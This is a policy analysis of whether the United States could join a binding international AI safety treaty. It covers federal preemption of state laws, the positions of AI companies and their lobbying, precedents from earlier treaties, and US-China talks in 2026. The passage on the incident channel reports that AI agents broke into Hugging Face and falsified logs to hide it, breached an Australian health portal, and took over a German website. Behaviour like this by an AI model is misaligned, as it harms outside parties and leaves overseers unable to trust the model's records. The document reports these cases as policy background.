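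Under the *Murphy* ruling, Congress can preempt state law only by regulating private parties or giving them rights, not by simply commanding state legislatures. The FRONTIER Act would be fairly safe because it regulates developers. If Congress banned state laws without setting federal rules, the ban would be easier to challenge, although Congress might save it by giving companies a right to be free of state regulation, as it did for airlines in 1978.

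### What the dispute means for an international agreement

The states cannot veto an AI agreement. If Congress passed a law to carry one out, California and New York could not exempt companies from it, and the law would override any conflicting state rule. By its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Both states also let regulators accept an equivalent federal incident report in place of the state one.

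Most agreements set minimum standards, so stricter state laws could usually remain. Trahan's floor would fit this kind of agreement well. Stricter state laws would conflict with an agreement if the United States promised other countries uniform rules, for instance by agreeing that a model approved in London could be sold across America without further checks. Congress would then have to override those laws.

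The dispute over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws does more harm before negotiations begin. The EU could rely on its AI Act to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention. An American delegation has no comparable federal statute, partly because of this dispute. Members of Congress who agree on incident reporting still disagree on whether a federal rule should replace California's.

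In theory, the United States could instead cite state laws as proof of compliance. From January 2027, developers will have to meet New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, which matches the one in the imagined incident agreement. But the federal government could not guarantee that New York would keep the law or share the reports, and it would be relying on the kind of law its own task force exists to challenge.

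### What a state can agree with a foreign government

California cannot sign an AI treaty. Article I of the Constitution forbids states to enter into treaties at all, and its Compact Clause requires Congress's consent for any "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power. The Supreme Court has read the clause to require consent only when an agreement would increase state power at the federal government's expense, although a literal reading would cover every arrangement a governor makes abroad. Most of the Court's cases on the clause concerned agreements between states.

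California tested the constitutional limits on state agreements with foreign governments when it linked its carbon permit market with Quebec's. The Trump administration sued in 2019, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled for California, holding that the arrangement was neither a forbidden treaty nor a compact that needed Congress's consent. Each side remained free to change its rules or leave.

A state could probably agree, on similar terms, to compare testing methods with Britain's AI Security Institute or to use the same form for incident reports. Sharing the reports themselves would be harder. SB 53 lets officials send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's law allows transfers to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones.

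A president could also try to use an international agreement against state AI laws. In 2003 the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to strike down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, because it interfered with executive agreements on compensation that the president had made with Germany and other countries. But those agreements settled claims, and the Court treats the president's power to do that as narrow, so a deal with friendly countries to keep AI regulation light would probably not override SB 53.

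### A legal bar, a political one or a bargaining position

Federalism would determine how Congress words the statute and which officials enforce it, but it would not legally prevent the United States from regulating frontier developers under a treaty. The First Amendment is a more serious legal limit, and it would apply regardless of federalism.

The political obstacle is larger, but it concerns preemption more than treaties. Senators who voted 99 to 1 to protect state laws would probably resist an agreement that overrode those laws, but they would have less reason to resist one that left stricter state rules in place. State leaders have not claimed authority over the international side of AI. In November 2026 the National Governors Association called for Washington to oversee national and international risks while states keep authority over how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors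 Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia also wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

At a summit, American negotiators may still cite federalism to ask for softer wording. Their counterparts can check whether a state official or legislature would have to act to carry out the proposed duty. If so, as with rules on local policing or schools, the request for a federal clause is reasonable. Congress and a federal agency could make OpenAI or Anthropic report incidents without any state action, so citing federalism to soften that duty would be a bargaining tactic.

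## What American AI companies want, and when industries have accepted treaties

OpenAI and Anthropic both asked Congress for binding safety rules in 2026, and both said that rules in one country would not be enough. Internationally, they have asked for looser arrangements, with OpenAI seeking common technical standards and Anthropic seeking verifiable coordination with China. Chip makers, cloud firms and companies that give their models away have other interests. How hard each company would fight a binding agreement depends on what it would have to give up.

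### What an obligation would cost, and what it would buy

A treaty requiring risk and incident reports would add little to the largest developers' costs. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes rules that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days, the deadline California already sets.

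Delay is a greater burden on developers. When OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in June, the government approved access customer by customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" and hoped for a broader release a couple of weeks later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed requiring developers to wait longer, holding a highly capable model for 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. A developer that waited while a rival did not could lose its lead.

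Companies also worry about their trade secrets. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for outside evaluators to work inside each frontier developer with access similar to an employee's, as supervisors do in some banks. They would see how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned at the time against requirements that expose trade secrets.

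A binding rule would protect careful companies from less careful ones. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and acknowledged in a post that this hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. In the same post, quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, OpenAI argued that shared standards keep cautious developers from ending up "at a competitive disadvantage". Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, Lawfare reported. A voluntary promise cannot provide that assurance for long. InfoCom notes that Amodei made this point when he welcomed the White House's voluntary accord, saying that a single company that backs out could put the public at risk.

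Companies also want one set of rules instead of many. OpenAI warned in September that differing national rules could fragment testing and reporting, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards*. A treaty that set minimum standards would not fix this unless countries also accepted each other's test results.

### Four kinds of company

Developers of closed models, such as Anthropic, run them on servers they control, so they can watch for misuse and withdraw a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. They could therefore comply with duties that continue after release. They also compete most directly with each other at the frontier, so they gain the most from a rule that slows everyone equally.

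An open-weight developer lets anyone download its model. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model, but nobody can reverse a release after thousands of people have copied the weights. The developer also cannot see most incidents, so it could not report them. Meta, for years the best-known American open-weight developer, refused to sign the EU code in July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law it was meant to explain. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI, which has released both open and closed models, argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". An agreement without China would hurt open-weight developers most, because their users could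 switch to a free Chinese model.

Chip makers could lose sales. A cap on training would reduce demand for Nvidia's processors, and governments might also want chips to help with verification, for instance by reporting their location. In August 2025 Nvidia publicly opposed building kill switches or backdoors into its chips. In May its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called American export controls on chips a failure. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants to tighten those controls, block shipments of chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese customers' remote access to data centres. Nvidia would therefore lose a market under an international deal on Anthropic's terms.

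Cloud firms would have to do some of the checking, because large training runs happen in data centres, many of which Microsoft, Amazon and Google own. An agreement would probably make them identify customers and report unusually large jobs. Their interests are mixed, because all three also hold stakes in frontier developers or train their own models. Foreign markets matter a great deal to them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in May 2025 that the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely would win the race between the United States and China. An agreement would help Microsoft if it made foreign governments more willing to trust American data centres, but letting foreign inspectors into those data centres might drive away customers with secrets to protect.

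### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said and done

OpenAI's position has changed a great deal since March 2025, when it asked the White House for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state laws. That November, it recommended that frontier developers agree on shared safety principles and said governments would need to cooperate across borders on bioterrorism and self-improving AI, according to *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025).

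By June 2026 OpenAI wanted mandatory federal testing of the most capable models. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the company's blueprint let the testing agency recommend changes but not block a release. In July Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards and could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In September Lehane called for mandatory national rules and compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

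NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI's proposed standards would cover how to measure capabilities, oversee automated research and classify incidents. OpenAI added that the standards would not automatically create licences, mandatory reviews before release or approval requirements. Governments could adopt all of this without a treaty. OpenAI later went further, saying that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. It described this as a shared standard and did not specify who would enforce it.

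OpenAI's conduct has sometimes fallen short of its statements. While it was calling for mandatory incident reporting, it had known for weeks that its agents had taken over a German website and had not made this public, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026). The company says it supported New York's RAISE Act, but its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the political group that spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote that law. Brockman gave as an individual, and many OpenAI employees objected, but foreign negotiators would have reason to ask whether the company's stated support or its president's donations reflect its real position.

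Anthropic started from a stricter position, supporting laws in 2025 that required developers to disclose their safety procedures. In June 2026 Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough, and compared frontier models to airliners, which need a regulator's approval before they fly. The same month the company said that the world should have the option of a verifiable pause, according to Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). It compared verifying a pause to nuclear arms control, but said it would be harder because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo.

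Amodei's September essay proposes three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among democracies and then coordination with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds principles for American legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei rejects a complete halt and wants to keep export controls on China throughout.

Anthropic has acted on part of this programme. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But its own trial of a waiting period will last 14 days, InfoCom reports, far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. The short trial is consistent with his argument that no company can wait alone, and also with the suspicion of some competitors and White House officials, reported by Geo News,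 that Anthropic uses safety to slow its rivals. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, so it has commercial reasons both to look responsible and to stay ahead.

The two companies disagree most clearly about state law. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* supports preempting state rules on frontier safety once Congress has passed a comprehensive framework. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Congress is divided over the same question, which could delay the statute that both companies say they want.

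### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

Companies' spending on lobbying depends more on their size than on their interest in AI safety. Federal disclosures for 2025 show that Meta spent about $26 million on all subjects, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Campaign spending was far larger, and most of it went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates.

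The two dominant networks were Leading the Future, which wants a single, light federal framework, and Public First, which wants stricter oversight. Anthropic gave Public First's advocacy arm $40 million, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. The table's spending totals and election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The amount Public First raised comes from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

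| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Money available | $140 million announced | $80 million raised, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| Bores primary, June | $8 million against him; he lost | $15 million for him |

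Leading the Future's better win rate does not show that it had more influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its most visible general election effort failed when Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, lost her seat. The group and its allies spent an estimated $4.1 million to $4.8 million supporting her. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* gives the higher figure and also found that both networks had largely withdrawn from general elections after the primaries. Public First also backed losing candidates, including several Republicans, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. But it helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major state AI laws in California and Colorado.

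Other companies spent separately. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported in February that Meta planned to put $65 million into groups working on state elections, while Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft gave to federal candidates of both parties through their own committees. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) found that Google and Meta were backing another super PAC together.

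The two networks fought over whether Congress should override state laws and how strict its own rules should be, and neither campaigned on a treaty. The result will still affect any international agreement, because the same members would vote on the law to implement it. Leading the Future's money may not have bought firm opposition to such a law. NDTV Profit notes that Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Florida's governor-elect, Byron Donalds, came out for state AI rules after the group had spent over $2 million on him.

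### Chemicals that industry gave up, and weapons it never sold

Four earlier treaties show how American industries behave when governments negotiate over their business.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. Producers had fought regulation for a decade, and DuPont had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new American rules began to look unlikely. Then the scientific findings grew more worrying, and an environmental group's lawsuit forced the Environmental Protection Agency to set a timetable for deciding on further rules. American producers faced limits that their foreign competitors might escape. In September 1986 their trade association endorsed an international limit on the growth of production.

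This support was for a mild treaty, but governments agreed on a stronger one that would halve CFC production and restrict CFC trade with countries that stayed out. The Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0 on 14 March 1988. DuPont had refused that month to stop making CFCs, but it reversed itself within weeks, after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over populated regions. It could afford to, since CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it expected to sell the replacements.

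Chemical companies had less to lose from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States signed in 1993. They did not sell chemical weapons, but many of their ordinary products could be used to make them. They would have to declare what they made and let international inspectors into some plants. Their trade association worked with negotiators for years on rules to protect confidential information, including "managed access", which lets a plant cover equipment or limit where inspectors go.

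The association then lobbied for ratification. The treaty would bar member countries from trading certain chemicals with non-members, and the association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. Many conservative senators opposed the treaty anyway, and supporters called off a 1996 vote that they expected to lose. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. Congress did not pass the implementing statute, later at issue in *Bond v. United States*, until October 1998.

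### Inspections that failed and a treaty left in a drawer

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspections, so in 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add them. American drug companies objected strongly to routine visits. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a microbe that a visitor could copy from a tiny sample, whereas a chemical plant can hide a sensitive process behind a cover. The draft gave the host country considerable control over what visitors saw, but this did not reassure the companies.

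In July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the protocol's whole approach, saying it would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The government also had its own secrets to protect, including research on defences against germ weapons, some of which came close to what the convention forbids. *The New York Times* revealed this research that September. The talks collapsed, and there is still no protocol.

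The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, aims to reduce tobacco sales. It requires large health warnings and wide restrictions on advertising, and encourages higher taxes. Tobacco companies had no substitute product at the time that would have replaced the lost income, and most opposed strong terms. Philip Morris said it supported a reasonable convention but fought many of the specific proposals. The United States signed in May 2004, but no president has sent the treaty to the Senate. More than 180 parties have joined without the United States.

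American tobacco regulation advanced through domestic law rather than a treaty. In 2009 Congress, with Philip Morris's support, gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco products. The company's smaller rivals complained that the advertising limits would lock in its position as market leader. A company can therefore welcome regulation at home without a treaty following.

The cases differ on these points:

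| | Montreal Protocol | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons protocol | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could companies comply and keep earning? | Yes, by selling substitutes | Yes; nearly all their products stayed legal | Yes, if inspections did not leak secrets | Only by selling less |
| Cost to American firms of staying out | Restricted trade with members | Up to $600 million a year, by industry's estimate | None comparable | None |
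| Trade secrets | Little at stake | Protected by rules that industry helped to design | Industry did not trust the protection | Little at stake |
| Stricter American rules on the way | Yes | No | No | Not until 2009 |
| Administration's position | Led the negotiations | Signed and sought approval | Rejected the draft | Signed, then took no action |

### How AI compares

The first condition, whether companies can comply and keep earning, depends on what the agreement requires. A duty to test models, secure their weights and report incidents would leave developers free to sell nearly everything they sell now, as the chemical treaty did for chemical makers. A cap on capabilities would be closer to the tobacco convention, because nothing replaces the income from a better model. Yet Altman and Amodei have both endorsed some form of limit, which tobacco executives never did. AI developers could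 still sell existing models if progress slowed, and they would lose less if everyone had to slow down. Neither would help Nvidia, which earns money from the race itself.

Penalties on outsiders worked in 1988 and 1997 because other countries could hurt American exporters. That is harder with AI because American companies supply many of the best models and chips. Most proposals instead put pressure on other countries. Altman's forum would give access to the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Washington should threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. Either idea might bring other countries in, but neither would penalise the United States for staying out. That would require a large market such as the EU to favour developers from countries that had joined the treaty, and its governments to risk losing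 access to American models.

On trade secrets, AI looks more like biotechnology than chemicals. Model weights are files, and a thief who copies them has the product. An insight about training may fit in a few sentences. Because training is easy to hide, inspectors would need deep access, which would make a leak more damaging. American developers have started to accept private evaluators, but they might not accept a Chinese official or an international inspector. Negotiators could reduce the problem by having each country inspect its own companies and share only the findings, though other countries would have to trust those findings.

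The threat of stricter rules at home has grown over the past year. States have begun to regulate frontier developers, and several federal bills are circulating. DuPont's industry wanted foreign competitors to face the limits it expected at home, and Lehane made a related argument, that standards must eventually extend beyond national borders. But the comparison holds only if Congress passes a law. If it doesn't, the easiest choice for a developer is still to praise international standards without being bound by them.

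An agreement to report incidents and compare tests would therefore meet most of the conditions under which industries have cooperated, except that it would carry no penalty for staying out. A licensing treaty with foreign inspections would meet few of those conditions.

### Is industry the main obstacle?

Many campaigners think so, and they have some good evidence. Congress has many points at which a determined group can stop a bill, so an industry that wants no law needs to win at only one of them. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made the same point after the midterms when he reminded supporters of regulation that they needed 60 votes in the Senate, NDTV Profit reported. Companies also helped popularise the argument that regulation would let China win, and officials now use it too.

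In all four treaty cases, the administration ended up on much the same side as the largest companies, so the outcomes alone don't show whether industry determined the government's position. The order of events is more informative. American officials were pushing for international limits on CFCs before the producers accepted them. The United States proposed a worldwide ban on chemical weapons in 1984, years before industry lobbied the Senate for one. In 2001 the government had reasons to reject biological weapons inspections that would have applied even if every drug company had supported the inspections. In the Council of Europe's AI talks, businesses largely stopped attending once the draft looked harmless to them, but the American delegation still held out.

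In 2026 the leading developers and the president openly disagreed. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all expressed support for Amodei's September plan, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that Trump called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" and said they could let China overtake the United States. Four of the most powerful people in the industry could not persuade him, and because he was not going to hold them to the plan, they risked little by supporting it.

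Government strategy is therefore a larger obstacle to American consent than industry is at present. Industry would matter more when Congress wrote the law to put an agreement into effect, because companies would argue over thresholds, inspectors and penalties. A president who wanted a treaty could probably get Anthropic and OpenAI to endorse one in principle. Nvidia and the open-weight developers would be much harder to win over, and they could block the bill by persuading only 41 senators to oppose it.

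## What the White House, Congress and China would accept

The Trump administration rejects any international body with power over AI, but it has agreed to discuss risks with China and to set up a channel for warnings about incidents. From January 2027, Congress will probably be more eager to regulate developers, though it cannot make a president negotiate a treaty or send one to the Senate. China says it wants AI kept under human control. Neither country has agreed to let the other check what its developers do.

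### What the administration has ruled out

Vice President Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*. But in the same speech he asked for international regulatory regimes that would foster AI instead of strangling it, which left room for rules that help American companies sell abroad.

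Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, went further at the United Nations that September, saying that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In New Delhi five months later, he argued that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people. He warned other governments against joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He did want some regulation, preferably by updating existing rules for particular sectors and uses. A safety treaty would instead regulate frontier models whatever their use.

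Trump repeated the position on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, at the summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific trade forum. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said its "bad elements" needed careful management, but did not say who should manage them.

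In September, after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, as WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported. In the same post, quoted in The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*, he took credit for stopping Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Trump therefore accepts government power over developers but wants to use it case by case, as his administration did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and a treaty would limit his discretion as well as the companies'.

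His colleagues distrust the companies' motives. Vance said that developers' requests for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman to slow down if they thought they should, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks was right that they need no legal permission, but he did not address their worry that a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals.

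### Signs of movement

Five days after Republicans lost the November midterms, CBS broadcast an interview in which Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" and seemed open to working on them with Democrats. He added that regulation must not push the country into "a deep second position", and claimed that China had no comparable limits, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). In fact, since August 2023 China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow content rules, and many of them must pass a security assessment and register their systems. But those rules mostly govern what a chatbot may say and would do little to stop a Chinese laboratory from training a dangerous model.

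Two days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the talks with China to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On 15 November, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that the declaration is about protecting supply chains, infrastructure and sensitive technology.

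Trump's APEC speech came four days after that declaration, so he evidently sees no conflict between the two. Together, the statements suggest the administration will make arrangements with one country or a few it has chosen, if they deal with security or testing and leave no outside body in charge. A binding promise to warn China about AI incidents could fit within those limits, but they rule out an international licensing authority, and nothing Trump said in November suggests he would reconsider one.

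### What the midterms change

Republicans lost both the House and the Senate (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). From January 2027, Democrats will decide which AI bills get hearings and floor votes, and will be able to subpoena companies and officials.

Democrats in Congress will not control the country's treaties, because only the president can submit one to the Senate, and he can decline to ratify it even after senators approve it. Democratic senators cannot vote on the Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, because no president has sent it to them. If one did, they would need Republican votes to reach two-thirds. Democrats also cannot easily get around the president with an ordinary bill, because he can veto it and an override takes two-thirds of both houses.

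Trump's term runs until January 2029, so he will decide what the United States signs at the Geneva summit in June 2027 and at the one planned in the United Arab Emirates for 2028. The new Congress could make it easier for his successor to join a binding agreement by passing a law on incident reports or testing that Trump was willing to sign, much as older statutes made it easier for the United States to join the mercury convention.

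Many Republicans will resist even that. In September the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI "we will lose the race to China", WYSO reported. He wanted companies to take the lead on safety.

Some Democrats and their allies want to go much further than reporting. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The article criticizes the bill's definitions as too broad. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat,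 also called for a pause and a ban and said they "can't wait until 2027", VOA reported.

If the Sanders-Casar bill passed, it would restrict American developers more than any text a summit is likely to produce, and no other country would have to agree. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January and then persuade colleagues to accept limits that China has not accepted. The Senate's record on such proposals suggests that will be difficult.

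### The 95 to 0 vote against one-sided duties

In July 1997, less than five months before governments met in Kyoto to finish a climate treaty, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. It advised the president not to sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or any that limited developed countries' emissions unless developing countries also took on specific, scheduled commitments in the same period. Both senators who wanted strong action on climate change and senators who wanted none voted for it.

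American negotiators could not meet the condition about developing countries. Governments had agreed in 1995 that these talks would place no new commitments on developing countries, and the resulting Kyoto Protocol set emissions targets only for developed ones. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway in November 1998. It said it would not send the protocol to the Senate until important developing countries participated meaningfully, and it never sent it. George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001.

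The Byrd-Hagel resolution had no legal force, but it showed in advance that the Senate lacked the votes for ratification. An AI treaty that limited American developers but not Chinese ones would probably meet the same response from both parties. Johnson's remark about losing the AI race resembles senators' concern in 1997 about losing jobs.

AI negotiators have an easier task than climate negotiators did in one respect, because only a few countries have companies that can train a frontier model, whereas almost every country emits greenhouse gases. If the United States and China accepted the same duties on the same date, the main objection would be gone. Senators could still easily invoke the condition about economic harm against a cap on training, but they would struggle to invoke it against a duty to report incidents.

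Identical duties can still be one-sided in practice if only one country's compliance is visible. American developers face reporters, lawsuits and employees who speak out, while Chinese developers work under censorship. Senators would therefore want to know how anyone could verify China's compliance.

### The United States and China in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The AI dialogue and the incident channel date from the September meeting. On 20 September, a few days before that meeting, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, held trade talks in New York with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. The two teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

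Neither Trump nor Xi went into the September summit asking for AI rules. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says that American officials announced the plan for an incident channel before the leaders met, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments then announced the channel and the Super Intelligence Dialogue, for exchanging views on risks and benefits.

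The United States and China moved faster on trade than on the AI channel. ABC News reported that a new Board of Trade, which handles tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods, began operating the week of the summit.

The November meeting was awkwardly timed. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

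Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included this. Xinhua's account of the meeting has only Xi's general remark about human control, so Bessent is the source for the claim that the leaders reached an agreement.

Bessent's wording also shifted during the interview from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The leaders may never have discussed the difference. If the understanding covers any military decision, it would rule out an air defence system that fires by itself at incoming missiles, but if it covers only major actions, it would rule out much less.

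Joe Biden and Xi made a similar promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their official accounts of the meeting. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons, but there is far less evidence for it. It would not bind OpenAI or Anthropic in any case, because it is about how armed forces make decisions.

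### Has the dialogue met?

The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council said "in November", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). News outlets had reported no separate session by early December, so it is uncertain whether the dialogue has met since the two governments set it up.

The uncertainty is partly about which meetings count as part of the dialogue. The word "next" implies that the governments regarded an earlier conversation as the first exchange, probably the one in New York on 20 September. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and officials could describe the leaders' discussion there as the promised session. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could announce a date or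 let the subject drop. There is a precedent for letting it drop, since the first government dialogue on AI between American and Chinese officials, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not become a regular series.

The incident channel could eventually lead to duties for companies. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government warns the other, and assign technical staff to the job. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country.

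AI agents built with an American company's models have already broken into outside systems, though the victims in these cases were not Chinese. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack, and the White House could have explained it only if OpenAI had told the government about it.

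Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the United States and China will go much beyond September's limited results. He said those results might already be close to the most that the relationship can accommodate.

### What China would want in return

McGuire reasons that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in that position has little interest in a limit that would preserve the gap. China has taken the same view of nuclear weapons, refusing to join arms control talks with the United States and Russia by arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

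If Washington wanted a cap on training runs, the most obvious thing Beijing could demand in return is an end to the export controls on chips. American officials regard those controls as the main protection for their lead. Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in chips and that he wanted to curtail its remote access to American ones. A serious limit on frontier AI would therefore require one of the two governments to give up what it currently values most.

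Incident warnings and shared testing methods are much easier to accept, because neither country has to slow its AI development. In Washington and Shenzhen, Xi spoke of communication and coordination, which is consistent with both measures. Published accounts do not show him offering inspections or limits on Chinese companies.

### The case against AI safety treaties

Nine days after Trump took office in 2025, Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published an argument close to what became the administration's policy. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) accepts that talking to other countries about safety is wise, but argues that the United States would be foolish to agree to formally binding constraints.

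They argue that the United States dominates AI, that its national security depends on staying ahead, and that China is working to undermine its position. They also think critics exaggerate the dangers, and cite research finding that AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats.

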